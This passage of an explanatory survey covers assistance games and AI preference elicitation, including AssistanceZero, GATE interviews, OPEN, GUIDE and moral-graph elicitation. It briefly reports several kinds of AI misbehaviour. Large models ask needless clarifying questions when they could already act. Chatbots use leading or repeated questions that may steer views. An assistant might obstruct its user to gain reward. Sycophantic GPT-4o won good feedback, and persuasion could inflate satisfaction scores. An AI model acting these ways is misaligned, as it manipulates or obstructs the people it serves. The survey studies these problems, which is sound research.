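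Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, as she would if working alone, they are worth 1.02. The robot then infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her items are worth 1.00, but the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's. Making one of each is her best choice whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, while someone working alone would prefer it only when θ is practically 0.5.

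Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid before the robot took over. When the person only tried to maximize reward, they went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. When the person was trying to teach, they visited the other good areas too. The robot did significantly better after the teaching demonstrations, across 500 randomly chosen reward functions for each setting.

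The robot learned most when it assumed that the person's behaviour was neither random nor perfect. It learned nothing from her route if it assumed she acted randomly. Assuming perfection also taught it less, because many different rewards would have led a perfect person along the same route.

### AssistanceZero

Planning takes a great deal of computation when an assistant is uncertain about the person's goal. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) reduced that computation by an exponential factor, but researchers continued to work with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) moved to a task with about 10^400 possible goals.

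The person and the assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. Only the person can see the target house, which comes from a collection of houses that people designed. Whenever either player places or removes a block, both gain a point if the change is correct and lose a point if it is wrong.

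Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard method for learning by trial and error. The blocks it placed early in training were mostly wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. After several adjustments, it built about 7% of the house. One adjustment was to reward the assistant only for blocks it placed itself, which the researchers warn could be dangerous because such an assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

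AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level by simulating many possible continuations of a game. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules and what counts as winning. The building assistant knows neither the target house nor what the person will do next, so its neural network estimates four things from the game so far:

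- the probability of each block type in each cell of the finished house
- the person's next action
- which of the assistant's own actions look promising
- how much reward the rest of the game will bring

The planner uses the second estimate to simulate the person's actions, and the first to score both those actions and its own. If a cell has a 70% chance of needing a brick, placing one there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40% the expected reward is −0.2, so the assistant does better to leave the cell alone until the person's actions reveal more. The network doesn't change during a game, but the assistant still learns about the person because each block she places or removes changes the estimates.

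The researchers also built two assistants with methods like those behind current AI products. One predicted what a builder would do next and acted when it was confident, much as an autocomplete program does. The other received further training to imitate an expert human assistant. They left out RLHF, partly because it is hard for anyone to judge a single step, such as moving left instead of up. This table shows results with two different simulated people, one built by imitating human players and the other by combining imitation with planning:

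| Simulated person | Assistant | Blocks placed or removed by the person | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 200 | – |
| Imitation | Best PPO version | 191 | 7% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 158 | 27% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Autocomplete | 240 | 2% |
| Imitation and planning | Trained to imitate an expert | 241 | 3% |
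| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then completed a practice round and built the same house four times, in varying order: alone, with the assistant trained to imitate an expert, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero learned several behaviors in training that no one had programmed. For example, when a participant removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the remaining wrong ones.

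The participants had a transparent blueprint of the house on their screens, so the study tested whether an assistant can infer a goal that the person already knows exactly. That is easier than helping someone who is still deciding what to build. The study was also small, but the gap between the ratings of 3.1 and 1.7 is large compared with their uncertainties, about 0.4 and 0.3 points.

### A limit on what efficient methods can guarantee

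AssistanceZero works well in its building task but comes with no guarantee. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an efficient method can guarantee in a game with many rounds. In each round, the person has a preference and acts on it. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the reward.

The number of possible policy pairs makes the problem difficult. With ten preferences and five actions each for the person and the assistant, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion. The paper's algorithms avoid searching them all. Over many rounds, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. The researchers proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms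 could solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe are hard.

The fraction comes from diminishing returns. An assistant's policy lists one response for each action the person can take. In each round she picks the action whose response suits her best, so another useful response adds less when the list already contains good ones. The simplest problem of this kind is to choose k items one at a time. Adding the most useful item at each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible total, so after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap is left. As k grows, this approaches 1/e, or about 37%.

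The 63% guarantee covers the worst case, and many games allow better results. But it has requirements that most assistants and users couldn't meet. The assistant has to observe the reward after every round. The person has to run her own algorithm, which plans for both players and changes the plan rarely enough for the assistant to catch up. Her preferences can change between rounds, but not in response to what the assistant does.

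An agreed code for announcing a change of plan would speed up learning. The total shortfall from the 63% benchmark would grow roughly as √T, where T is the number of rounds, instead of T^(3/4). Over 10,000 rounds, leaving aside other factors, the shortfall would be 100 points instead of 1,000.

### Resolving the goal in one round

In some games, a single action can fully reveal what the person wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot are building one of two shapes. They have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall one needs one at the side and one on top. The robot initially believes there is a 20% chance that the goal is the wide shape.

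The person places a block at the side. A robot that takes this at face value reasons that someone building the wide shape had to do so, while someone building the tall shape would have done so half the time. Its belief in the wide shape rises to

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top. If the person had put her own block on top, the robot would have put its block at the side. Either way they end up with the tall shape, and a person who wanted the wide one could not prevent it.

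A robot that interprets the person's actions as teaching reasons differently. If she wanted the tall shape, she could have made that clear by putting a block on top first, with no extra effort, since the order of the two blocks doesn't matter. She put it at the side, so the robot becomes certain that she wants the wide shape and adds the second side block.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution when every goal has its own signalling action and signalling has no downside for the person. Their algorithm checks these conditions and then finds the solution about as quickly as if the robot already knew the goal. The proof also assumes the person is almost perfectly rational, and they tested the method only in simulation.

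### When the model of the person is wrong

The main objection to assistance games is that they depend on the machine's model of the person. In the train example, the assistant assumed that a meeting would probably appear in the calendar if punctuality mattered. If the traveller rarely uses her calendar, waiting for an entry would mislead the assistant. The block-building robot assumes that the person is trying to teach it, but she may simply be building.

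Suppose 20% of people want the wide shape, as the robot believes. Those who want the tall shape and aren't trying to teach place their block at the side half the time. The team then builds the right shape this often:

| | Person just builds | Person acts to teach |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes actions at face value | 80% | 80% |
| Robot interprets actions as teaching | 60% | 100% |

Milli and Dragan (2019) proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that, whatever the task, a robot that mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching does no better than one that mistakes teaching for ordinary behaviour. The proof compares both errors with the case where a person just does the task and the robot takes her actions at face value. Replacing that robot with one that reads her actions as teaching can't improve the results, because the first robot is by definition the best partner for her. If she starts teaching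 instead, the results can't get worse, because she adapts her teaching to a robot that takes her actions at face value.

They also used demonstrations from 60 people who moved around a grid with tiles of three colours, each either safe or costly. Half earned points only for themselves. The other half knew a learner would see their route, and earned extra points if the learner did well. Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching was again the worse error. Surprisingly, the robot that took actions at face value did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant.

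One reason is that people teach in different ways and to different degrees. Only 70% of the people trying to teach were fitted better by the standard model of teaching than by the model of ordinary behaviour. In simulations, this mixture lowered the accuracy of the robot built to assume that people are teaching to 90%, which explains only part of its poor performance with real people.

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot that interprets actions as teaching responds more strongly to what the person does, which gives her more control even if its model is inaccurate. That is true for someone who wants the wide shape, who otherwise couldn't get it. But someone who wants the tall shape and doesn't know the convention fails to get it half the time, so the extra control is useful only to people who learn how the robot interprets them.

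Milli and Dragan also proved that a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring goals. Suppose only people with one particular goal ever take a certain action. Knowing exactly how often they take it improves predictions but doesn't help the robot infer their goal, because the action reveals the goal regardless. The robot needs accurate probabilities for actions that people with different goals might take, and a model can predict well overall while getting those probabilities wrong.

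The building task shows a similar pattern. Laidlaw and colleagues made eight models of the person, using 18 recorded games from five people for those that involved imitation. Four of them illustrate the differences:

| Model of the person | Error in predicting people's actions (lower is better) | Share of house finished alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
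| Rational planner, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The researchers trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all eight. Assistants trained with the two rational models did worst. Those trained with a combination of imitation and planning did best, although pure imitation predicted people's individual actions slightly better.

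Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way, with a language model playing the user. How well the model imitates a user would then matter a great deal. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that a simulated user based on GPT-4o stated its needs simply and directly, which can make an assistant look better than it would with real people. Simulators are improving, but the one in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) still produced valid conversations for only 46.2% of tasks, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier one.

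The basic game also assumes that the person knows her own reward from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still learning which options they liked. An assistant that accounted for this usually helped, but one that assumed they already knew what they wanted could leave them worse off than having no assistant.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes an assistant that tries to increase the person's influence over what happens next without estimating what she wants. For the traveller, that might mean buying a flexible ticket so she could decide later whether the tight connection worried her. But the assistant would still need to know something about her preferences to judge whether the flexibility was worth the extra fare.

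## Language models that interview people about their preferences

When the assistant chose between booking a train, waiting and asking, the question it might ask was already fixed. In many tasks, so many preferences could matter that finding the right question is the harder part. A language model can look for it by interviewing the person, which *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) calls generative active task elicitation, or GATE. In the study, a model questions someone for five minutes about one kind of decision, such as which articles to read, and then predicts that person's decisions in new cases. The model chooses every question itself, unlike the two-hour interviews behind the digital twins, which followed a script about the person's life.

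### Four ways to describe a task to a machine

Li and colleagues compare methods on two axes. The first is whether the method is passive, meaning the person provides everything without being questioned, or interactive, meaning each query can depend on earlier answers. The second is whether the person labels examples or writes freely.

| | Passive | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Supervised learning: the person labels a set of articles | Active learning: the program picks which article to label next |
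| Free text | Prompting: the person writes a description | GATE: the model asks questions and the person answers in words |

Someone who writes that she likes articles about tennis may follow the professional circuit or want to improve her serve. A program that has only her description must guess, but an interviewer can ask. Li and colleagues tried three styles of question:

- **Invented examples.** The model makes up an article, such as one on fusion cuisine, and asks whether the person would be interested in it.
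- **Yes-or-no questions.** The model might ask whether the person enjoys articles about health.
- **Open-ended questions.** The model might ask what hobbies the person has and what draws them to those hobbies.

The 388 participants were English speakers in the United States. Each used one method for up to five minutes, with GPT-4 as the interviewer in the three GATE versions. Afterwards the participant and GPT-4 separately judged the same new cases, which came from one of three tasks:

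- whether the participant would like to read each of 16 newspaper and magazine articles
- whether stealing a loaf of bread would be acceptable in each of 28 situations, for example if the thief is hungry or the bread was stolen from them first
- whether each of 54 strings of text looks like a well-formed email address

GPT-4 estimated the probability that the participant would say yes. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the participant said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The main measure was the area under a curve showing how much this score improved over the five minutes, which rewards methods that learn quickly. For example, if the improvement rises steadily to 0.10 in the first minute and stays there, the area is 0.45. If it takes all five minutes to rise steadily to 0.10, the area is 0.25.

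### What the interviews added

Open-ended questions did significantly better than written prompts for articles and email addresses, and for articles they also beat both kinds of labelling. For judgments about stealing bread, they only matched written prompts. In their preprint, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) report that interviews beat written prompts in 7 of 10 settings on the measure that rewards speed, and in 6 of 10 on the final score. Predictions tended to improve quickly during interviews and then level off, so part of the advantage of interviews is that they save time.

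The evidence for open-ended questions is weaker for email addresses than for articles. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o make the predictions from the same conversations, open-ended questions kept their lead for articles but fell behind for email addresses. Written prompts were also a weak baseline in the email task, since they made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". The task arguably tests what people know about email addresses more than what they want.

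The tie on stealing bread may have occurred because people find it fairly easy to write down a principle such as "only to survive", which would leave an interviewer less to discover. The study had about 30 people per method, so it could also have missed a moderate difference.

Participants found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and often less so, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes-or-no questions. They also said the interviews raised points they hadn't considered, more so when the topic was bread or email addresses than when it was articles.

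People who wrote prompts tended to overestimate how much they had covered. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how fully they had described their reading tastes at 5.3 on average before seeing the test articles and 3.9 afterwards. For their views on stealing bread, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8. People seem to need concrete cases to notice what they left out, and an interviewer can supply some of those cases early enough to be useful.

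### Repeated and leading questions

A model guided only by the conversation can get stuck on one subject. In their first exchange with Mixtral, an open model that Li and colleagues also tested, one person said they loved post-apocalyptic fiction. More than ten questions later, Mixtral was still asking about it. When the person asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about running as a way to build resilience, "either in a post-apocalyptic scenario or in real-world emergency preparedness".

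*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (2024) describes a simulated conversation in which GPT-3.5 got a positive answer, asked a closely related question and then repeated that question. Human participants noticed the same problem with GPT-4 in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024). One complained that the chatbot kept asking "the same exact question in the same way", and another that it seemed to have "its own 'agenda'". Newer models may repeat themselves less.

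Leading questions are harder for participants to notice. In one of the conversations about bread, GPT-4 asked how the person viewed the role of "societal systems and structures" in creating situations where people feel compelled to steal. The question presupposes that these systems play a role. To check whether interviews had shifted people's views, Li and colleagues compared how often interviewed people and prompt writers said yes to each test case, and they saw no such effect. But only 30 people wrote prompts about bread, and shifts in opposite directions would cancel out in the averages. A question that raises something a person has never considered may also lead them to form a preference on the spot.

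### Choosing the next question by expected information gain

An interviewer is less likely to repeat itself if it keeps a record of what it is still unsure about. Handa and colleagues measure this uncertainty with entropy. If θ stands for the person's preferences and p is the probability of each candidate for θ, then

H(θ) = −Σ p · log₂ p, summed over the candidates.

The entropy is 0 when the interviewer is certain. When four candidates are equally likely, it is 2 bits, the number of perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find the right one. The expected information gain of a question q is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

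EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ P(answer) · H(θ | answer), summed over the possible answers.

Suppose an assistant knows nothing about a new traveller and considers four profiles equally likely. She might pay extra for a safer connection, for first class, for both or for neither. Here are four questions it could ask:

| Question | How the four profiles would answer | Average entropy left | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
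| Would you rather be on time if it cost nothing? | All four say yes | 2 bits | 0 |
| Would you pay extra for both? | One yes, three no | ¾ × log₂ 3 = 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Would you pay extra for a safer connection? | Two yes, two no | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Would you pay extra for neither, one or both? | One "neither", two "one", one "both" | ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits | 1.5 bits |

The first question sounds relevant but can't teach the assistant anything, because every profile gives the same answer. The last is the most informative.

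These figures assume that she always answers in line with her profile. If the question about a safer connection were so confusing that she gave the wrong answer 20% of the time, its expected gain would drop from 1 bit to 0.28 bits.

The question that reveals the most about a person may also not be the most useful one for the task. Suppose first class is sold out, so the assistant only needs to know whether she would pay for a safer connection. It starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about that, and asking her directly removes all of it. Asking "neither, one or both" removes only half a bit on average, because "one" could mean either upgrade.

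### OPEN and GUIDE

Handa and colleagues built OPEN, a system that applies this calculation to news articles. GPT-4 first lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science. The program then creates many imaginary readers, each with a different set of weights on those features. It considers comparisons between options with two features each and picks the comparison with the highest expected gain. GPT-4 turns that comparison into a plain question with an example for each option. After the person answers, the program uses the noisy-rationality formula to give more weight to the imaginary readers who would probably have made the same choice.

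About 40 people tested each version of the system. They answered questions for five minutes and then chose one New York Times article from each of 15 pairs. OPEN's predictions improved faster than those of GPT-4 working alone. They were also better than GPT-4's predictions when GPT-4 had the answers to OPEN's questions, so GPT-4 was losing information when it made predictions as well as when it asked questions. Predictions were much worse when people had to interpret the lists of features themselves instead of reading plainly worded questions.

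OPEN could learn only about the ten features on GPT-4's list, and only from choices between two options. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions worked far better than comparisons, but OPEN's formula could not use the answers to such questions.

In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) tried to remove both limits with a system that recommends investment portfolios. The system keeps its estimate of the investor's preferences outside the language model, as 200 weighted guesses about how much the investor cares about each dimension, such as risk or income. The language model words the questions, converts free-text answers into scores on each dimension, and suggests new dimensions when the investor mentions something the existing ones don't cover. The system checks that each suggested dimension matches measurable features of the portfolios before adding it.

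GUIDE can ask the investor to compare two portfolios, to say which of two dimensions matters more, or to confirm a rule such as "nothing above 40% risk". It calculates how much each question is expected to reduce uncertainty about how the investor would rank the portfolios, and asks the one with the highest score, with some adjustments so that it doesn't ask mostly one type of question. A question that can't change the ranking scores zero.

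The starting guesses come from a survey of American investors. For example, if older investors in the survey tend to have shorter time horizons, the system can start by assuming that an older client does too. Developers can read each rule as an English sentence and edit or reject it before anyone uses the system. This would be much harder if the assumption were implicit in a language model.

No people took part in the tests. Claude Sonnet 5 played five investors, such as a cautious retiree and a young person willing to take risks, each with hidden preferences over 75 portfolios. This table shows the average regret, meaning how far the recommended portfolio fell short of the best one for that investor:

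| Method | After 1 question | After 5 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.455 |
| PEBOL, the system from the 2024 paper on Bayesian optimization | 0.651 | 0.461 | 0.348 |
| GUIDE with comparisons only, no survey data and no new dimensions | 0.442 | 0.233 | 0.077 |
| GUIDE with comparisons only | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| Full GUIDE | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.081 |

Tiwari and colleagues credit the strong start to both the survey data and the discovery of new dimensions. But adding the survey data without the discovery step left regret after the first question almost unchanged, at 0.444. The extra question types helped only slightly in the first five turns, and after that the full system got worse. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that late questions of a rarely used type disturbed already good estimates.

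The comparison with OPEN and PEBOL probably overstates GUIDE's advantage. GUIDE ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the other two ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model. The simulated investors also valued portfolios by a weighted sum of features, which is close to the form GUIDE assumes. Language models that interviewed the investors without any of these systems did much better than OPEN and PEBOL. GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner than these language models for two of the five investors and was only competitive with them for the other three.

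Simulated people can be a reasonable guide to which method works best, but not for every subject. Li and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4 playing the participants. Methods that did well with simulated people generally also did well with real people when the subject was articles or email addresses, but not when it was stealing bread. Choosing a portfolio may be more like choosing articles, at least for an experienced investor. But GUIDE's simulated investors had fixed preferences from the start, and a first-time investor may not.

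### Training models to ask better questions

Standard training may discourage questions. Annotators usually compare single answers, so a model learns to answer at once, and Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, cite evidence that models trained this way ask fewer follow-up questions. Their own method rewards a small model, Mistral 7B, for questions that lead to better answers:

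1. The small model receives a request, such as how to prepare for a job interview, and asks up to three questions. Another model plays the user, whose life story the small model cannot see.
2. GPT-4, which can see the life story, writes a personalised answer to the same request.
3. The program simulates ten conversations and keeps the one that makes GPT-4's answer most likely.
4. The small model trains on the questions in that conversation and on its own answer at the end, and the process repeats.

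After two rounds of training, GPT-4 rated the trained model's answers above the original model's in 72% of cases. Without training on its own answers, the model lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. Training on GPT-4's answers instead taught it to make up personal details that the user had never mentioned.

GPT-4 both wrote the target answers and judged the results, so the 72% partly measures agreement with GPT-4's version of a personalized answer. For example, one target answer gives job interview advice to Zara, a fictional astrophysicist who sails and has been receiving anonymous letters. The advice brings in both the sailing and the letters, which a real person in her position might find odd.

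In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues at Google trained a small model to ask general questions before specific ones. They took detailed profiles of people's tastes in films and removed one piece at a time, from the most specific, such as a dislike of animated musicals, to favourite genres. A larger model wrote a question to reveal each piece. The small model then learned to ask these questions in reverse order, rebuilding the profile from nothing.

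With simulated users, the overlap in wording between the rebuilt profile and the true one rose from 0.40 to 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. Keeping earlier questions in the record with their answers also reduced repetition, perhaps because a "yes" means little without the question it answers. Keeping the questions improved the trained model's results but made the untrained model's worse. The untrained model stopped repeating itself, but its new questions were not useful.

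### When to stop asking

Even a good question takes time to answer. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) value a question by how much its answer should improve the final result, much as the train-booking assistant did. In their example, an assistant asked for a picture of a family having breakfast could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably worth more.

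For training, they took very detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as a short request. The assistant, based on the small model Qwen3-8B, could ask a simulated user as many questions as there were hidden details. Its reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description. Training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the assistant couldn't ask anything, it recovered about 14% of the details with or without training, so training had improved its questions rather than its guesses. Its questions also grew by about 22 to 37 words each, and some of the gain may have come from fitting more into each one.

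When the assistant could decide when to stop asking questions, it tended to stop too early, and the share of hidden details it recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower on average. It had been trained only with a set number of questions, so its training never included deciding when to stop. Pranav M R and colleagues also trained a version with impatient simulated users, who could stop answering at any point. They expected this version to learn to ask the most valuable questions first, but it did no better with impatient users than the version trained without them.

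They then tested the assistant on 76 people, in 456 sessions. Each person saw a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered up to 15 questions, but could stop at any time. People got significantly closer matches with the trained assistant than with the original model, while answering fewer questions and spending less time. This is some of the best evidence that training with simulated users can help real ones. But the participants, like the builders with a blueprint in the Minecraft study, could already see exactly what they were aiming for.

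Large models can have the opposite problem and ask when they have no need to. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested this with logic problems about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching pairs. Suppose a group is choosing an apartment and one of its preferences is unknown. The assistant should do one of three things:

- If the same apartment is best whatever the missing preference turns out to be, it should choose that apartment.
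- If the best apartment depends on the missing preference, it should ask about it.
- If no apartment meets the group's budget and commuting limits, it should propose the smallest change to those limits, since no answer about preferences would help.

GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of 4,320 problems. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in problems where the model already had enough information to act, as did 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551 errors. Both models detected missing information reliably, but were less reliable at judging whether it mattered.

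The wording of the task explains some of this. The researchers also used pairs of very similar problems, where the model should act in one and ask or propose a change in the other. GPT-6 Astra got both right in 76.7% of pairs, and in 98.3% when the instructions spelled out what each kind of response had to contain. Developers may therefore be able to prevent many unnecessary questions with clearer instructions, though real requests rarely have a single provably correct next step.

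The benchmark also doesn't account for the time and effort a question takes. If the missing preference decides between two apartments that the group would like almost equally, the benchmark still scores asking as the right response. The answer would barely improve the result, and a busy group might prefer the assistant to pick one.

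## Dialogues in which people form their preferences

Most people have never considered what would make a farm robot respectful to its neighbours. They have to work out an answer when asked, so an interviewer won't find an existing preference. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a chatbot that helps people work out such an answer and then uses the conversation to judge behaviour on their behalf.

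### From a conversation to a reward function

Participants watched clips of a simulated orchard with four plots, each belonging to one agent. A blue agent moved around picking apples, and the question was whether it behaved respectfully. The dialogue had four steps:

1. The program groups many clips by similarity and shows the participant a typical clip from each group. She says whether the blue agent is respectful and why.
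2. A language model reads her answers, guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others she could consider. She explains which of them matter to her.
3. If this changes her idea of respect, she goes back and revises her answers.
4. The model judges a new set of clips, and she labels and explains the one it is least sure about.

The program measures how unsure the model is with

uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|.

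If the model gives one clip probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, its uncertainty about that clip is 0.9. If it gives another clip 0.95 and 0.05, its uncertainty is 0.1, so the program asks about the first clip.

The method puts the whole conversation into a language model's prompt, adds a text description of a new clip, and takes the more probable of the two labels as the verdict. Blair and colleagues call this a verbal reward model. It doesn't involve training a new model on the participant's answers. Its verdicts could serve as rewards for training an agent, but the study tested only the verdicts.

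The 21 participants came from the University of Waterloo in Canada. Another nine used the system for dilemmas in which a self-driving car has to choose whom to put at risk. After the dialogue, which took 16 to 18 minutes on average, everyone labelled 50 scenarios. The researchers used 30 of these to train neural networks and the other 20 to compare the dialogue with a version that had the same kind of examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue.

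| Method | Examples per person | Respect | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 4 or 6 | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations only | 4 or 6 | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 30 | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 30 | 48% | 77% |

The respect scores average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful clips, so guessing would get 50%. The system ran on GPT-3.5, and a newer model would probably do better with the same conversations. The gain from reflection is less certain for the car dilemmas, where the estimate for nine people ranged from 4 to 27 percentage points.

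The dialogue was most useful where people disagreed. Participants used 12 different features between them to judge respect. One considered only whether the agent stayed in its own plot, while three others used seven features each. Only two participants used the same set. A network trained on their pooled labels did no better than guessing. People agreed more about the car, and there networks with plenty of labelled examples did better than the dialogue.

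Participants labelled the test clips after the dialogue, which makes the gain from reflection harder to interpret. Suppose the model suggests that picking up rubbish is a sign of respect. A participant who had never thought of this agrees, then labels the clips accordingly. The verbal reward model has the suggestion in its prompt and predicts her labels well, while the version without reflection predicts them poorly. Reflection would improve accuracy whether she had recognised something she cared about or had gone along with the suggestion.

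In interviews, several participants said the suggestions had led them to rethink what respect meant, while at least one kept their original view. Participants' labels still differed widely after the dialogue, so the system didn't push everyone towards one definition. But it could have pushed different people in different directions, because its suggestions depended on each person's earlier answers.

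*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), an earlier paper on the same system, lists three design aims: the system should require no technical knowledge from users, ask them for few examples and capture their individual differences. The paper does not list limiting the system's influence on users.

### Values cards and the moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used a dialogue method called Moral Graph Elicitation to look for values that people on opposite sides of an issue could share. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and had each choose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. The questions came from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what she should do, a parent whose son refuses to do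 his homework, and someone who asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used.

Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as something a person looks for when making a choice, and not merely as a means to an end. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion counts as a value.

Participants said how ChatGPT should respond, often with a rule or a slogan. A GPT-4 chatbot then looked for the value behind the position, for example by asking about a time they had lived by that value or about someone they admired for it. The chatbot then wrote a "values card" listing what a person with that value pays attention to. Participants could ask for changes until they were satisfied.

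Participants then read stories, written by GPT-4, about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and judged whether each person had become wiser. In one story, a parent shifts focus from instilling discipline to sparking curiosity. The parent realises that both were meant to give the child a sense of achievement, and that curiosity does this better. When most participants agreed that a change was an improvement in a given context, the program drew an arrow from the old value to the new one.

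The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, a method designed for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if people judge it wiser than other values that themselves score highly. On the abortion question, people with personal experience of the decision most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy". That value rose to the top under PageRank as more judgments came in, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is one value on one question, so it is limited evidence that the method finds expertise.

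Participants liked the process, which took them about 15 minutes. Almost all of them (97%) ended up with a card, and 89% felt well represented. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial, 71% said the process had clarified their thinking. When participants saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, 89% thought its position was fair. An appendix to the paper describes this 89% as people endorsing the wiser value ahead of their own, which is a stronger claim, because someone can consider the position fair and still prefer their own value.

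The agreement between participants is also hard to interpret. Of 71 possible arrows with enough votes, the researchers dropped only two because people disagreed about the direction. But GPT-4 wrote the stories, and the researchers designed its instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Showing another group an equally convincing story about the opposite change could help test this.

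Little follow-up work has examined whether the graph leads to better AI behaviour. In the grant proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to train a model, have crowd workers evaluate it and publish a paper, but the grant's final report gives no results. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* (2024) is a small model trained to name the values behind its answers. It was trained on synthetic conversations, not the participants' graph, and has no accompanying paper. The 500 participants therefore judged the process without seeing how a model trained on its results would behave.

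### Why satisfied users are not enough

A chatbot could persuade people to want what it is good at providing and then ask whether they are satisfied, and they may well say yes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that this is a general problem for systems that try to satisfy preferences. If people form preferences partly through interaction, the system helps produce the answers it is scored on, so a high score can't show whether it served people well or changed what they wanted. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o also did well on user feedback.

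In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern about values that systems collect as free text. After a long conversation, it is hard to separate what users would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. The group, which includes all three designers of the moral graph, argues that the graph's more structured format helps filter out slogans and passing impulses. They still list how to distinguish real moral help from subtle manipulation as an open question.

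Kanwal and Tran think AI systems can't avoid influencing people. They discuss a rule under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, whatever the person's preferences turn out to be. Doing nothing always satisfies this rule, so a cautious system would often do nothing.

Their alternative is to treat a person's preferences and beliefs as things that change during the interaction, and to have the system predict its effect on them. The system would try to improve the person's wellbeing within five constraints:

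- **Inner coherence.** It should not create lasting conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values.
- **Reflective endorsement.** The person should still approve of what happened when looking back on it.
- **Bounded influence.** It should not shift the person's preferences too far or too fast.
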